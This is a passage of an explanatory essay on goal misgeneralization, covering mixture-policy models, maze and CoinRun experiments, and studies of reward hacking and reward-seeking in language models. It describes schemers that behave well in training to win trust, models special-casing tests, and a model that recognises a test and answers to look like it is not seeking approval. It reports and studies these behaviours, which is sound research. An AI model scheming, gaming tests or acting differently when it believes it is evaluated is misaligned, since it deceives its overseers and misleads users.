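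Shah and colleagues say that a policy can learn a wrong goal even when every score it receives in training is correct, because the scores fit more than one goal. They call this feedback underspecified, and distinguish it from the incorrect feedback that leads to reward hacking.

Langosco and colleagues think a wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad situations. Customers will probably complain on the first day about an assistant that gives muddled answers, but one that confidently cites the right page could mislead them for months.

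Outsiders often lack the records needed to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal or was trained on the wrong reward. Shah and colleagues could not determine which explained why InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting, because the people rating its answers in training may have preferred such advice.

### A policy as a weighted mixture

If scores cannot separate two goals, a natural next step is to ask what training does to a policy that contains some of each. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model of this. The policy is a weighted mixture of fixed sub-policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$:

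$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = w_1\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + \dots + w_N\,\pi_N(y \mid x).$$

Each weight depends on an adjustable number $\eta_i$. A larger $\eta_i$ gives sub-policy $i$ a larger share, and the shares sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{e^{\eta_1} + \dots + e^{\eta_N}}.$$

To answer a question, the policy in effect picks sub-policy $i$ with probability $w_i$ and lets it answer. Training can change only the numbers $\eta_i$. If $r_i$ is the average training reward of sub-policy $i$, the whole policy earns $\bar R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, and gradient ascent changes each number at the rate

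$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

A sub-policy gains if it does better than the current average. The factor $w_i$ appears because training can reinforce a sub-policy only as often as the policy uses it.

With two sub-policies, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, so $r_1 - \bar R = w_2(r_1 - r_2)$ and $r_2 - \bar R = -w_1(r_1 - r_2)$. This gives

$$\dot\eta_1 = w_1 w_2 (r_1 - r_2), \qquad \dot\eta_2 = -\,w_1 w_2 (r_1 - r_2).$$

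The weight $w_1$ depends only on the difference $\eta_1 - \eta_2$, through the same function $\sigma$ as before, and the chain rule gives

$$\dot w_1 = 2\, w_1^2 w_2^2\, (r_1 - r_2).$$

If the first sub-policy earns more, its weight rises towards 1, more slowly as it gets close. If both earn the same, the right-hand side is zero, so a refund policy that starts out 30% truth-telling and 70% manual-following stays that way however long training lasts. When developers estimate the gradient from samples, the weights may drift at random, but the rewards do not favour either sub-policy.

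Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, for any number of sub-policies whose rewards are not all equal, the weight of every sub-policy that earns less than the maximum goes to zero. They also prove that, among the sub-policies tied for the maximum, the weights that started larger grow relative to the others.

The second result needs at least one worse sub-policy, since otherwise the weights don't change. To see why it holds, let $v_i = e^{-\eta_i}$, which is small when the weight is large, and let $Z = \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. Then $\dot v_i = -(r_i - \bar R)/Z$. If two sub-policies have equal reward, $v_i$ and $v_j$ fall at the same rate, so the gap between them stays fixed. Since $w_i/w_j = v_j/v_i$, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller grows as $v_i$ and $v_j$ shrink.

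Suppose the refund assistant starts with 20% weight on telling the truth, 40% on following the manual, and 40% on guessing, which always earns 0. The equations then give these stages:

| Stage | Truth | Manual | Guessing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Early | 23% | 60% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Later | 14% | 84% | 2% | 0.98 |
| Later still | 8% | 91% | 0.5% | 0.995 |

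Truth-telling earns full reward throughout but loses more than half its weight. The developers would see only the last column, which keeps improving. If the starting weights for truth and manual were swapped, truth-telling would reach 91%.

How much can be concluded from this depends on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that under natural gradient ascent, a variant that adjusts each step for how strongly the weights affect behaviour, sub-policies that earn the same reward keep their original ratio. Real networks also differ from the model because training changes the sub-policies themselves. Still, an accurate reward does not favour truth-telling over manual-following in either version of the model.

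### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues also built language models that behave roughly like such mixtures. They took Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and an existing set of easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared under the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and only the label changed. From 375 questions they wrote 1,500 example answers by two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After training on these examples, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time.

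They then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same kind of questions. Training on label B instead produced the reverse pattern.

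Mixture weights of one half should have roughly doubled the accuracy under label A, but it rose by less. The researchers attribute this to their tests, which always took the model's most likely answer and so magnified small initial imbalances. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

The pattern held across several changes to the experiment. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under label A and fell from 44% to 0% under label B. In another version, the researchers replaced the labels with two kinds of question, science and reading comprehension. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34%, while accuracy on science questions fell from 37% to 0%.

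Another version removed the names. One sub-policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The reward depended only on final answers to label B questions, where the Chinese-reasoning sub-policy did well. After training, the share of label A questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese rose from 40% to 95%, and its accuracy on label A questions fell from 55% to 11%.

The reward in these experiments checked whether the answer was correct. It would have scored a refusal under label B as 0, just as the refund reward model scores an outdated answer as 0. But training contained no label B questions, so the reward never scored such a refusal.

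A larger version used six labels and twenty sub-policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one sub-policy that answered under exactly those three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under A, D and F and fell to 0% under B, C and E.

The researchers also replaced the labels with years. Three sub-policies answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. They supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the example answers. After reinforcement learning on questions dated 2025, the model used the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time. After a second round on questions dated 2026, it used the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. Accuracy on questions dated 2027 was 0 throughout. A developer who kept retraining on the latest questions would fix each year's failure, but the model would fail again on the next year's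 questions.

In the first of those rounds, the sub-policies with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026 are truly tied, because both answer questions dated 2025 and earn full reward. The one that had three times as many examples finished well ahead. This fits the result about tied sub-policies, although the researchers did not design the experiment to test it.

Barzdukas and colleagues stress that their constructions are deliberately artificial and may not resemble natural failures. They taught the model to refuse, so the refusals are unsurprising. None of the mixtures contained a sub-policy that answered under every label, which was the intended behaviour, so the experiments cannot show how often training would have favoured it. They do show that an accurate reward in one setting can make a capable model stop using the same capability in another.

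### Motives that fit the same training

Real networks don't come with named sub-policies. The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris described in December 2025, applies similar reasoning to motives. Barzdukas and colleagues regard their own mixtures as a special case of it. Its basic unit is the "cognitive pattern", meaning any piece of computation in the AI that influences what it does. A causal graph traces what follows from the actions a pattern chooses in training:

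$$\text{pattern} \to \text{actions} \to \text{task results} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in deployment}$$

Training keeps and strengthens patterns whose actions earn reward, so the patterns that drive behaviour after deployment are likely to be the ones whose actions in training most helped them get selected. Three kinds of motive fit that description equally well.

Fitness-seekers aim at something near the right-hand end of the graph, such as reward or influence, for its own sake. Schemers pursue some long-term outcome beyond the graph and seek influence in deployment as a means to it. Kludges, as Mallen and Shlegeris call them, are bundles of narrower drives toward things further to the left that happened to lead to reward in training, such as passing the visible tests or pleasing the user.

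In the refund shop, a fitness-seeking assistant gives the answer it expects to score 1. A scheming assistant has another aim, and gives correct answers so that the shop will deploy and trust it. A third might have a bundle of drives, such as matching the manual, citing a page and sounding confident. All three score 1 on every training question. But when a manual entry is outdated, the third assistant quotes the old rule. The fitness-seeker states the new rule, at least while it expects someone to grade the answer. The schemer's answer depends on what serves its other aim at the time.

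Honesty also scores 1 in this shop, and the other motives can't score higher because an accurate reward model has no mistakes to exploit. Accuracy therefore makes the intended motive tie with the others, and something else has to make training favor it.

The model leaves out influences that could matter more than selection. An AI system might change its motives by reflecting on them. Systems that remember, communicate and keep learning after deployment might also pick up motives from one another, much as people pick up desires from their culture that evolution did not select for. For present systems, though, the graph is useful because it shows that identical behaviour in training can come from motives with very different consequences.

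### Is the intended goal the simplest one?

One hopeful reply is that ties between goals do not matter if training reliably picks the simplest goal that fits the rewards, and the intended goal is the simplest. For example, "say what is true" is a shorter instruction than "say what is true unless a notice has changed the rule, and then say what used to be true".

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a form of simplicity bias in which a function's prior probability falls exponentially with its complexity. If each extra bit of description halves the probability, a goal that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely. When several goals earn the same reward, a bias that strong could determine which one the policy learns in most cases.

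But "say what the manual says" is short too, and it's less work to carry out because the model can skip the notices. Carlsmith notes that arguments of this kind assume any difference in simplicity between two models comes only from the content of their goals. A network also has to contain the computation that turns a goal into answers, and a goal with a shorter description may need a longer computation.

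Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because a proxy may use simpler features or be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so gets more practice. Shah and colleagues say that the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns sooner than others, will typically make one goal much more likely, but that the concept of goal misgeneralization doesn't predict which. Simplicity may well favour the intended goal in some tasks, whereas an accurate reward model can't favour it over another goal that earns the same reward in training.

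### Counting the goals that fit

Pessimists sometimes use a counting argument instead. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a short online note, gives the general form. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then something drawn from it is much more likely to be an X. Applied to training, the argument is that countless goals fit the training scores but only a few of them are acceptable outside training, so training will probably find a bad one. Carlsmith considers a version about schemers, in which many different long-term goals would each give a system reason to behave well in training.

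Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning. Their main objection is that the same argument would show that neural networks cannot generalize at all. Suppose a network learns the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. There are $2^{20}$ (about a million) ways to answer the other 20, and only one is entirely right. If every way were equally likely, the network would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right. Trained networks often do far better than that on new questions of a familiar kind, so they are not random draws from the functions that fit the training data.

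What the count lacks is a prior, a statement of how likely each goal was before the scores came in. Bayes' rule makes this explicit for the two refund goals:

$$\frac{P(\text{truth} \mid \text{scores})}{P(\text{manual} \mid \text{scores})} = \frac{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{truth})}{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{manual})} \times \frac{P(\text{truth})}{P(\text{manual})}.$$

Both goals predict perfect scores, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay the same, no matter how many other goals would also fit.

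A looser version of the counting argument partly survives this criticism. Its defenders claim only that many goals fit the training reward, that nobody has a good theory of which ones training favours, and that we therefore shouldn't be confident of getting the intended one. They add that networks generalize as well as they do partly because researchers spent years finding ways to prevent overfitting, the learning of patterns that hold only in the training data. Researchers have no comparable experience with goals. This seems a fair reason for caution, but weak evidence for any particular bad outcome.

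Two goals that earn the same reward in training are enough to show that an accurate reward model *need not* produce the intended goal, however many other such goals exist. Claiming that training will *probably* produce a bad goal requires a prior over what networks learn, and at present that prior has to come from experiments.

### Could pretraining supply the right goal?

The strongest reason for optimism about language models is that they may already have the concept their developers want before reinforcement learning begins, because their pretraining includes an enormous amount of text about truth, honesty, customers and outdated manuals. Reinforcement learning would then only need to attach behaviour to that concept.

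A model can know what its user wants and still not act on it. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the assistant knows she would rather have a video call, but it books a restaurant anyway and tries to talk her into going, because its goal was always to arrange restaurant meetings.

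Pretraining also gives a model several concepts that could fit the same rewards. It has read about truth, but also about official documents and what graders like to hear. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "this code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct" fit the labels equally well. The two give different answers only when the engineer would misjudge the code, for example because it has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

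The mixture model suggests that pretraining could help most by setting the starting weights. Among sub-policies that earn the same reward, the one that starts ahead tends to increase its lead. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward could therefore strengthen whichever reason for good answers pretraining made most common, whether that is honest help or copying the nearest document. Developers can influence the starting weights through the text they choose and the examples they train on first, but they would have to test the result on questions where the goals lead to different answers.

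## Experiments in which correct rewards produced the wrong goal

The fifth premise is that when several goals would earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward model's accuracy decides which one a policy learns. Testing this requires a reward that is correct throughout training and a later situation in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Both are easy to arrange in games and mazes. The reward is usually a line or two of code, so the test doesn't depend on the accuracy of a learned reward model, and researchers can rearrange a level after training and watch where the agent goes.

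### Coins, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues published what they describe as the first demonstrations of a correct reward producing the wrong goal. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then placed the coin at random in the test levels. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

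Moving the coin only partly separates "get the coin" from "go right", because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. The researchers therefore calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it. The real agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, which suggests that the coin still had some influence on its behaviour. "Go to the wall" would also explain most of the behaviour, though further tests favoured "go right". The critic, which predicts reward, learned from the same correct rewards but picked up a different proxy for the coin, based on location.

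In Keys and Chests, the agent explores a maze, picks up keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent had little reason to leave a key behind. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The surplus keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward, but the agent had learned to pursue keys even though they were only a means to the reward.

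These agents did what their training taught them, since the CoinRun agent had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level. The wrong goal therefore came from the limited training levels, not from an error in the reward. The game's code gives nothing to an agent that runs past a displaced coin, just as the refund reward model gives 0 to a stale answer.

### An agent that follows the wrong guide

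Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that nobody had designed to fail. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world with obstacles, in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It earned positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot in the same world visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to copy the bot and usually got the order right on its first try.

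The researchers then swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it, skilfully avoiding obstacles but collecting repeated penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck hurt the score less, because an agent that does nothing useful usually scores 0 or 1, while the one that followed the anti-expert scored well below zero.

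This agent received its past rewards as an input. Some agents with that input learn to change their behavior when the rewards turn bad, as in the slot-machine example. This one could in principle have learned to do so too, but it didn't, presumably because copying the expert worked so well in training. So giving a policy accurate rewards while it acts does not ensure that it uses them.

In a tree-chopping gridworld, the agent's own progress changed the conditions it faced. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing, so the best policy spares them when they are scarce. There are no separate training and test periods, and the world never resets. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that there were usually ten trees, and any improvement raised its reward. As it got better, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world and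 then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to hold back, and the worlds settled at six to nine trees.

Shah and colleagues tested the agent at intervals with a fixed number of trees. They rated its behaviour on a scale where roughly 0 means moving at random and 1 means greedily heading for trees. Around the time of the collapse, the agent still went for trees when there were only one to three. Later, its rating with that few trees was close to 0.

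It is debatable whether "chop as fast as possible" was a wrong goal or just a lack of foresight. The agent had never experienced scarcity and could not know how slowly a bare world recovers, whereas the refund assistant has the notices in front of it. The experiment is better evidence that correct rewards can come too late. They repaired the agent's behaviour only after it had done the damage, and in versions where a bare world never regrew, the agent had nothing left to learn from.

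The clearest support for the fifth premise in their paper comes from a gridworld experiment with a comparison group. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, hitting a monster gives −1, and a shield destroys a monster on contact but gives no reward itself. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. Another trained on 200-step episodes, long enough for the monsters to be gone part of the time. In 200-step tests, the agent trained on short episodes kept gathering shields after the monsters had disappeared, and it ate fewer apples than the other agent.

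Both agents had the same correct reward, so the difference must have come from the situations they met in training. Even the short episodes contained evidence against "always prefer shields", because the agent ate some apples and never earned any reward for a shield. The agent's behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there was a monster.

### What maze agents come to prefer

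In most of these demonstrations, the researchers designed the environment so that a proxy would be available. The results show that correct rewards can produce a wrong goal, but give little evidence about which goal to expect. Brown and Young (2026) studied that question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by training agents in many different ways and recording what each came to prefer.

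Brown and Young trained agents to navigate small random mazes from images. Each maze contains a goal object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Reaching the object gives a reward of 1, and each step that doesn't reach it gives −0.1. Twelve agents each learned to reach one of the twelve possible objects. Brown and Young then copied these agents and trained each copy on a second object, which gave 96 more agents and a total of 108.

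With one object in the maze, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is "go to the red cross", "go to any cross", "go to anything red" or "go to whatever object is there". To find out which of these best described each agent's goal, Brown and Young put the agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The 24 objects they used included one colour and two shapes that no training goal had had. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

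Nothing in the agents' training concerned choices between objects, so they could have chosen erratically, for example by preferring a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond, and a diamond to a cross. Brown and Young tested for this by giving each object a single score per agent and predicting choices from the difference between two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to a maze agent's choices. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict choices between the rest.

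The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some that Brown and Young trained in mazes with a second, worthless object as a distraction. That accuracy is good evidence that these agents have goals in the predictive sense, because a short list of numbers predicts what they do in situations they never encountered in training.

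Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. The reward for reaching a red cross does not favour its colour or its shape, so this pattern must come from the network and the images.

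Earlier goals also survived later training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned a weaker preference for the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red highly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Turner had suggested that a habit that already secures the reward leaves little gradient for learning another, and that seems to have happened here.

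"Wrong goal" describes this experiment less well than the others. An agent trained on a red cross makes no mistake by choosing a blue cross over a red ring, because training rewarded neither. The experiment shows how preferences form in cases the reward did not cover, and a developer who cared which object the agent chose would have needed to train it on that choice.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

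Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences using only a description of an agent's training. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. List the features of an object as a vector $\phi$ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 under "red", a 1 under "cross" and zeros elsewhere.

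2. Give the simulated agent ten adjustable numbers $w$. The value it places on an object is $v = \phi \cdot S w$. The saliency matrix $S$ is the same for all agents, and it determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over to another.

3. Turn values into choices. Faced with objects $a$ and $b$, the simulated agent reaches $a$ first with probability $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1)$. The 1 stands for reaching neither.

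4. Simulate training. If $p = \sigma(v_g)$ is the probability of reaching the goal object when it is alone in the maze, adjust $w$ by gradient ascent on
$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$
The second term rewards some randomness, so the simulated agent never becomes perfect. For a second training stage, carry on from the $w$ that the first stage produced.

5. Compare the simulated choices with those of real agents, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ until they match as well as possible. That means fitting 57 numbers in total, shared by all 298 agents.

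Once these numbers are fixed, the fourth step has a simple solution. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $v_g$ is $(1-\tau v_g)\,p\,(1-p)$, so training stops when the goal object's value reaches $1/\tau$. Along the way, the value of any other object $\phi'$ changes by

$$\Delta v' = \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}\,\Big(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\Big),$$

where $v_g$ is the goal object's value before the stage began. The fraction measures how similar the two objects are to the network. The bracket is how much the agent still has to learn, and it explains the crowding out: if the agent already likes red things, a red cross starts with a high value and there is less left to learn about crosses.

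Putting Brown and Young's fitted numbers into this formula gives the following predictions for two training histories. The last three columns are for a maze with a blue cross and a red ring.

| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Value of a red cross | Reaches blue cross | Reaches red ring | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | 1.43 | 58% | 9% | 33% |
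| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 1.43 | 20% | 37% | 43% |

Both simulated agents finish training with the same value for the red cross, so they do equally well on the task they were most recently rewarded for. They make opposite choices in the new maze because of what they learned earlier. These results are illustrative model predictions, not observed frequencies, but they follow the pattern Brown and Young found in real agents.

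Latent policy gradients predict agents' choices well, though far from perfectly. Brown and Young measure the error as the average KL divergence between real and predicted choices. The method's error is 0.153 on training histories held out from the fitting, compared with 0.368 for guessing that every outcome is equally likely. Even scoring features separately for each agent, from its own observed choices, only reduces the error to 0.125. The method picks the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or in 79.0% when the calculation excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

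In a harder test, the method is fitted only on agents with one stage of training, and it predicts the choices of two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half that of guessing. A version that uses only the last stage does much worse, so the earlier stage matters. The order of the stages matters less than the case studies suggest. A version that treats both stages as simultaneous has an error of 0.155 on held-out histories, barely above that of the full method.

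The findings about particular features may not hold outside these mazes. Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and one training run per history, and networks of that type are known to favour shape when classifying. Langosco and colleagues got the opposite result from a similar test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. In both studies, the agent consistently favoured one feature, but the reward did not determine which one.

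### Honest code that taught a model to cheat

The best-known language-model experiment with correct labels works differently. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, asked whether a model could learn to cheat from examples in which it never cheats. Their tasks are small programming problems that come with test cases, one of which is wrong. A model can write correct code and fail that test, or it can "hack" by adding a special case that produces the wrong answer the test expects. (Nothing in their training rewarded these hacks, so this is not reward hacking in the sense of exploiting an error in the reward model.)

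The researchers first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. In it, they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten replies to each problem, kept one that a language-model judge considered honest, and then filtered again. They also checked many of the replies by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning the model had written before its code.

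Finally, they trained models to reproduce these replies with the system prompt removed, which they call re-contextualization. As a control, they trained models on the same replies with the prompt left in. They tested the models on new problems of the same kind. GPT-4o-mini hacked less than before in the control condition, as one would expect after practice on honest answers, but it hacked significantly more when trained with the prompt removed.

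The same 146 replies had different effects on other OpenAI models:

| Model trained | Hacking after training with the prompt removed | Compared with leaving the prompt in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose, with the strongest effect | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Rose | Higher |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |

Azarbal and colleagues tested other models to rule out subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output does not visibly express it. They expected subliminal learning to work only between copies of the same base model. Removing the prompt raised hacking relative to the control for every model, so they concluded that subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, though it may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

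Training on honest replies with the prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the prompt left in. This comparison is easy to overrate, because a model that practises hacking only when a prompt tells it to may mainly learn to follow the prompt, and so hack less in tests without one.

### Did the reasoning carry the habit?

One objection is that the honest replies were honest only in their final answers. The model had been told to pass the tests when it wrote them, and its reasoning often shows this. In one reply, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and one test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a workaround, and then wrote the correct code. A model trained on that reply is trained both to consider the workaround and to reject it.

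After a reader asked, Azarbal and colleagues counted how common this was. Half of the reasoning traces mention test cases, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one of them is wrong. Of ten random replies, they judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. They accept the objection as the likely mechanism, and conclude that developers may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes. They do not report training on the code alone, with the reasoning deleted, which would be the natural check. If hacking still rose, the increase could not depend on the written reasoning.

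Turner took the result as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. The result supports this view less than it seems to, because the written reasoning is part of the reply. Training therefore raises the probability of every word in that reasoning, and nobody disputes that a model trained to write about test cases will write about them more. Turner's view also covers hidden processing inside the network, which the experiment doesn't examine.

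The experiment is also not reinforcement learning against a reward model. Write $x$ for the plain prompt, $x^{+}$ for the prompt with the instruction to pass the tests, and $\pi_0$ for the model that wrote the replies. Training with the instruction removed minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x^{+},\ \text{honest})}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This makes the model respond to the plain prompt as it used to respond to the other prompt when it stayed honest. In RLHF, the current policy writes replies under the same prompt it trains on, so most of them would contain the reasoning that prompt normally produces. Some replies would also be hacks and score 0, which would make any reasoning that tends to lead to hacks less likely. Here the data contains no hacks, so training doesn't discourage that reasoning.

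A model that imitated these replies perfectly would never hack on the training problems, because every reply is honest. The rise in hacking therefore depends on imperfect learning. Plausibly, GPT-4o-mini learned the preoccupation with tests faster than the honest ending, whereas the GPT-4.1 models were already hacking often and had more to learn from the ending. If so, longer training might reverse the effect.

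Azarbal and colleagues distinguish their result from goal misgeneralization because the training and test problems come from the same distribution and no feature of the problems separates them. A commenter on the post replied that filtering is itself a shift, since the training data contain no hacks and the tests allow them. Either way, the experiment supports a narrower claim than the post's title suggests, which is that selecting final answers with perfect accuracy does not control what a model learns from the rest of the reply. The researchers add that this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why leading models cheat on tests today.

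A related post, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reports that encouraging misbehaviour during sampling and removing the encouragement for the weight updates strongly induces misbehaviour, while the opposite change in prompts reduces it. The reductions occurred in environments whose rewards reinforced bad behaviour, so they do not test accurate rewards, but they make it more believable that the mismatch between prompts drives the effect.

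### From mazes to large language models

Much of the recent evidence of language models going wrong after further training does not bear on the fifth premise, because the training signal was bad. Some models learned from deliberately harmful examples, and others learned to exploit flawed rewards. The Alice and Bob experiment is more relevant because it used reinforcement learning with rewards that were correct in training, but its designers had planted the competing policies beforehand.

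Shah and colleagues report a language-model case in which nothing was planted, although it also involved no rewards or weight updates. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each example had two unknowns, whose values the model had to ask the user for before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given "6 + 2", however, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. Gopher is several generations old and a current model might not make this mistake, but the case shows that a model can follow a pattern in its examples even when that conflicts with a stated instruction.

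Some features of the maze results probably don't carry over to language models. Maze agents start from random weights, so their values can come only from the network's design and a few million steps of experience. A language model already has concepts such as honesty and outdated documents when reinforcement learning begins. The latent policy gradient method also depends on listing every feature of the objects in advance. Brown and Young could do this for their objects, but nobody has a comparable list for conversations.

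The persistence of early goals seems more likely to carry over to language models, at least in outline, because developers train them in stages too. If it does, it could help as easily as harm. A disposition to tell the truth that a model acquired in pretraining might survive later training on narrow tasks, just as the preference for blue diamonds survived training on red crosses. It is hard to guess from the mazes how strongly it would survive, because both training stages were equally long there, whereas a language model's pretraining is usually far longer than its later training.

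The effect of varied training is harder to judge. In CoinRun, the researchers put the coin in the same place throughout training, and randomizing its position greatly reduces the failure. Language models train on far more varied material, which must break up many accidental correlations like this one. But some features stay fixed however broad the training is. For the refund assistant, one of them is the date, because every training question comes from before launch.

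None of the experiments described here combines ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards known to be correct, and a pretrained model in which nobody had planted the competing goals. The refund shop could be used for such an experiment. Researchers could train several pretrained models on questions where the manual and the truth agree, check every score, and then ask about manual entries that a notice has overturned. If the models split between the two goals despite having the same rewards and questions, the difference would have to come from what they had learned before this training.

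## Policies that pursue the grader's approval

Unlike the agent that runs past a coin, which has no concept of a score, a large language model has read about graders, reward models and training runs, so it could acquire the goal of getting a high score. If training reliably produced that goal, an accurate reward model might seem enough to make the policy behave as people want, because the policy would be trying to earn high scores and the reward model would give them for that behaviour.

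### Three reasons for giving a true answer

Three hypothetical refund assistants all earn a reward of 1 on every training question. The truth-teller aims to tell customers the current rule, which is what the reward model scores. The approval-seeker works out which answer the grader will score highly and gives that one. The habit-follower consults the manual, quotes it and cites the page, because those steps earned reward in training.

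Their answers differ once a manual entry goes out of date and a notice announces the new rule:

| What the assistant believes about the grader | Truth-teller | Approval-seeker | Habit-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accurate reward model will score this answer | New rule | New rule | Old rule |
| Nobody will score this answer | New rule | Hard to predict | Old rule |
| The grader now rewards the manual's wording, right or wrong | New rule | Old rule | Old rule |

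The approval-seeker does better than the habit-follower as long as it expects accurate grading, because it has a reason to read the notices. But a false rumour about the grading is enough to change its answer, and its goal gives it no guidance when there is no grader.

The table suggests an experiment. Researchers could change only what a policy believes about its grader, and see whether its behaviour follows.

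### Why a prompt is a poor test

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model has a concept of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes that grader will reward. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor watching a deployed system. A policy can earn high reward without any concept of reward, so high reward alone does not count as reward-seeking. The definition covers a policy that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means, for example to stop developers from changing some other goal the policy has.

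The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to state them in the prompt. Researchers tried this by adding a note to simple Python tasks, telling models that the grader rewarded one coding style and another party preferred the opposite style. They then swapped the preferences. Models often ignored the note unless the prompt also told them to think about it. When they did, some recognised the conflict as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so its answer would count as evidence against approval-seeking even though it was seeking approval.

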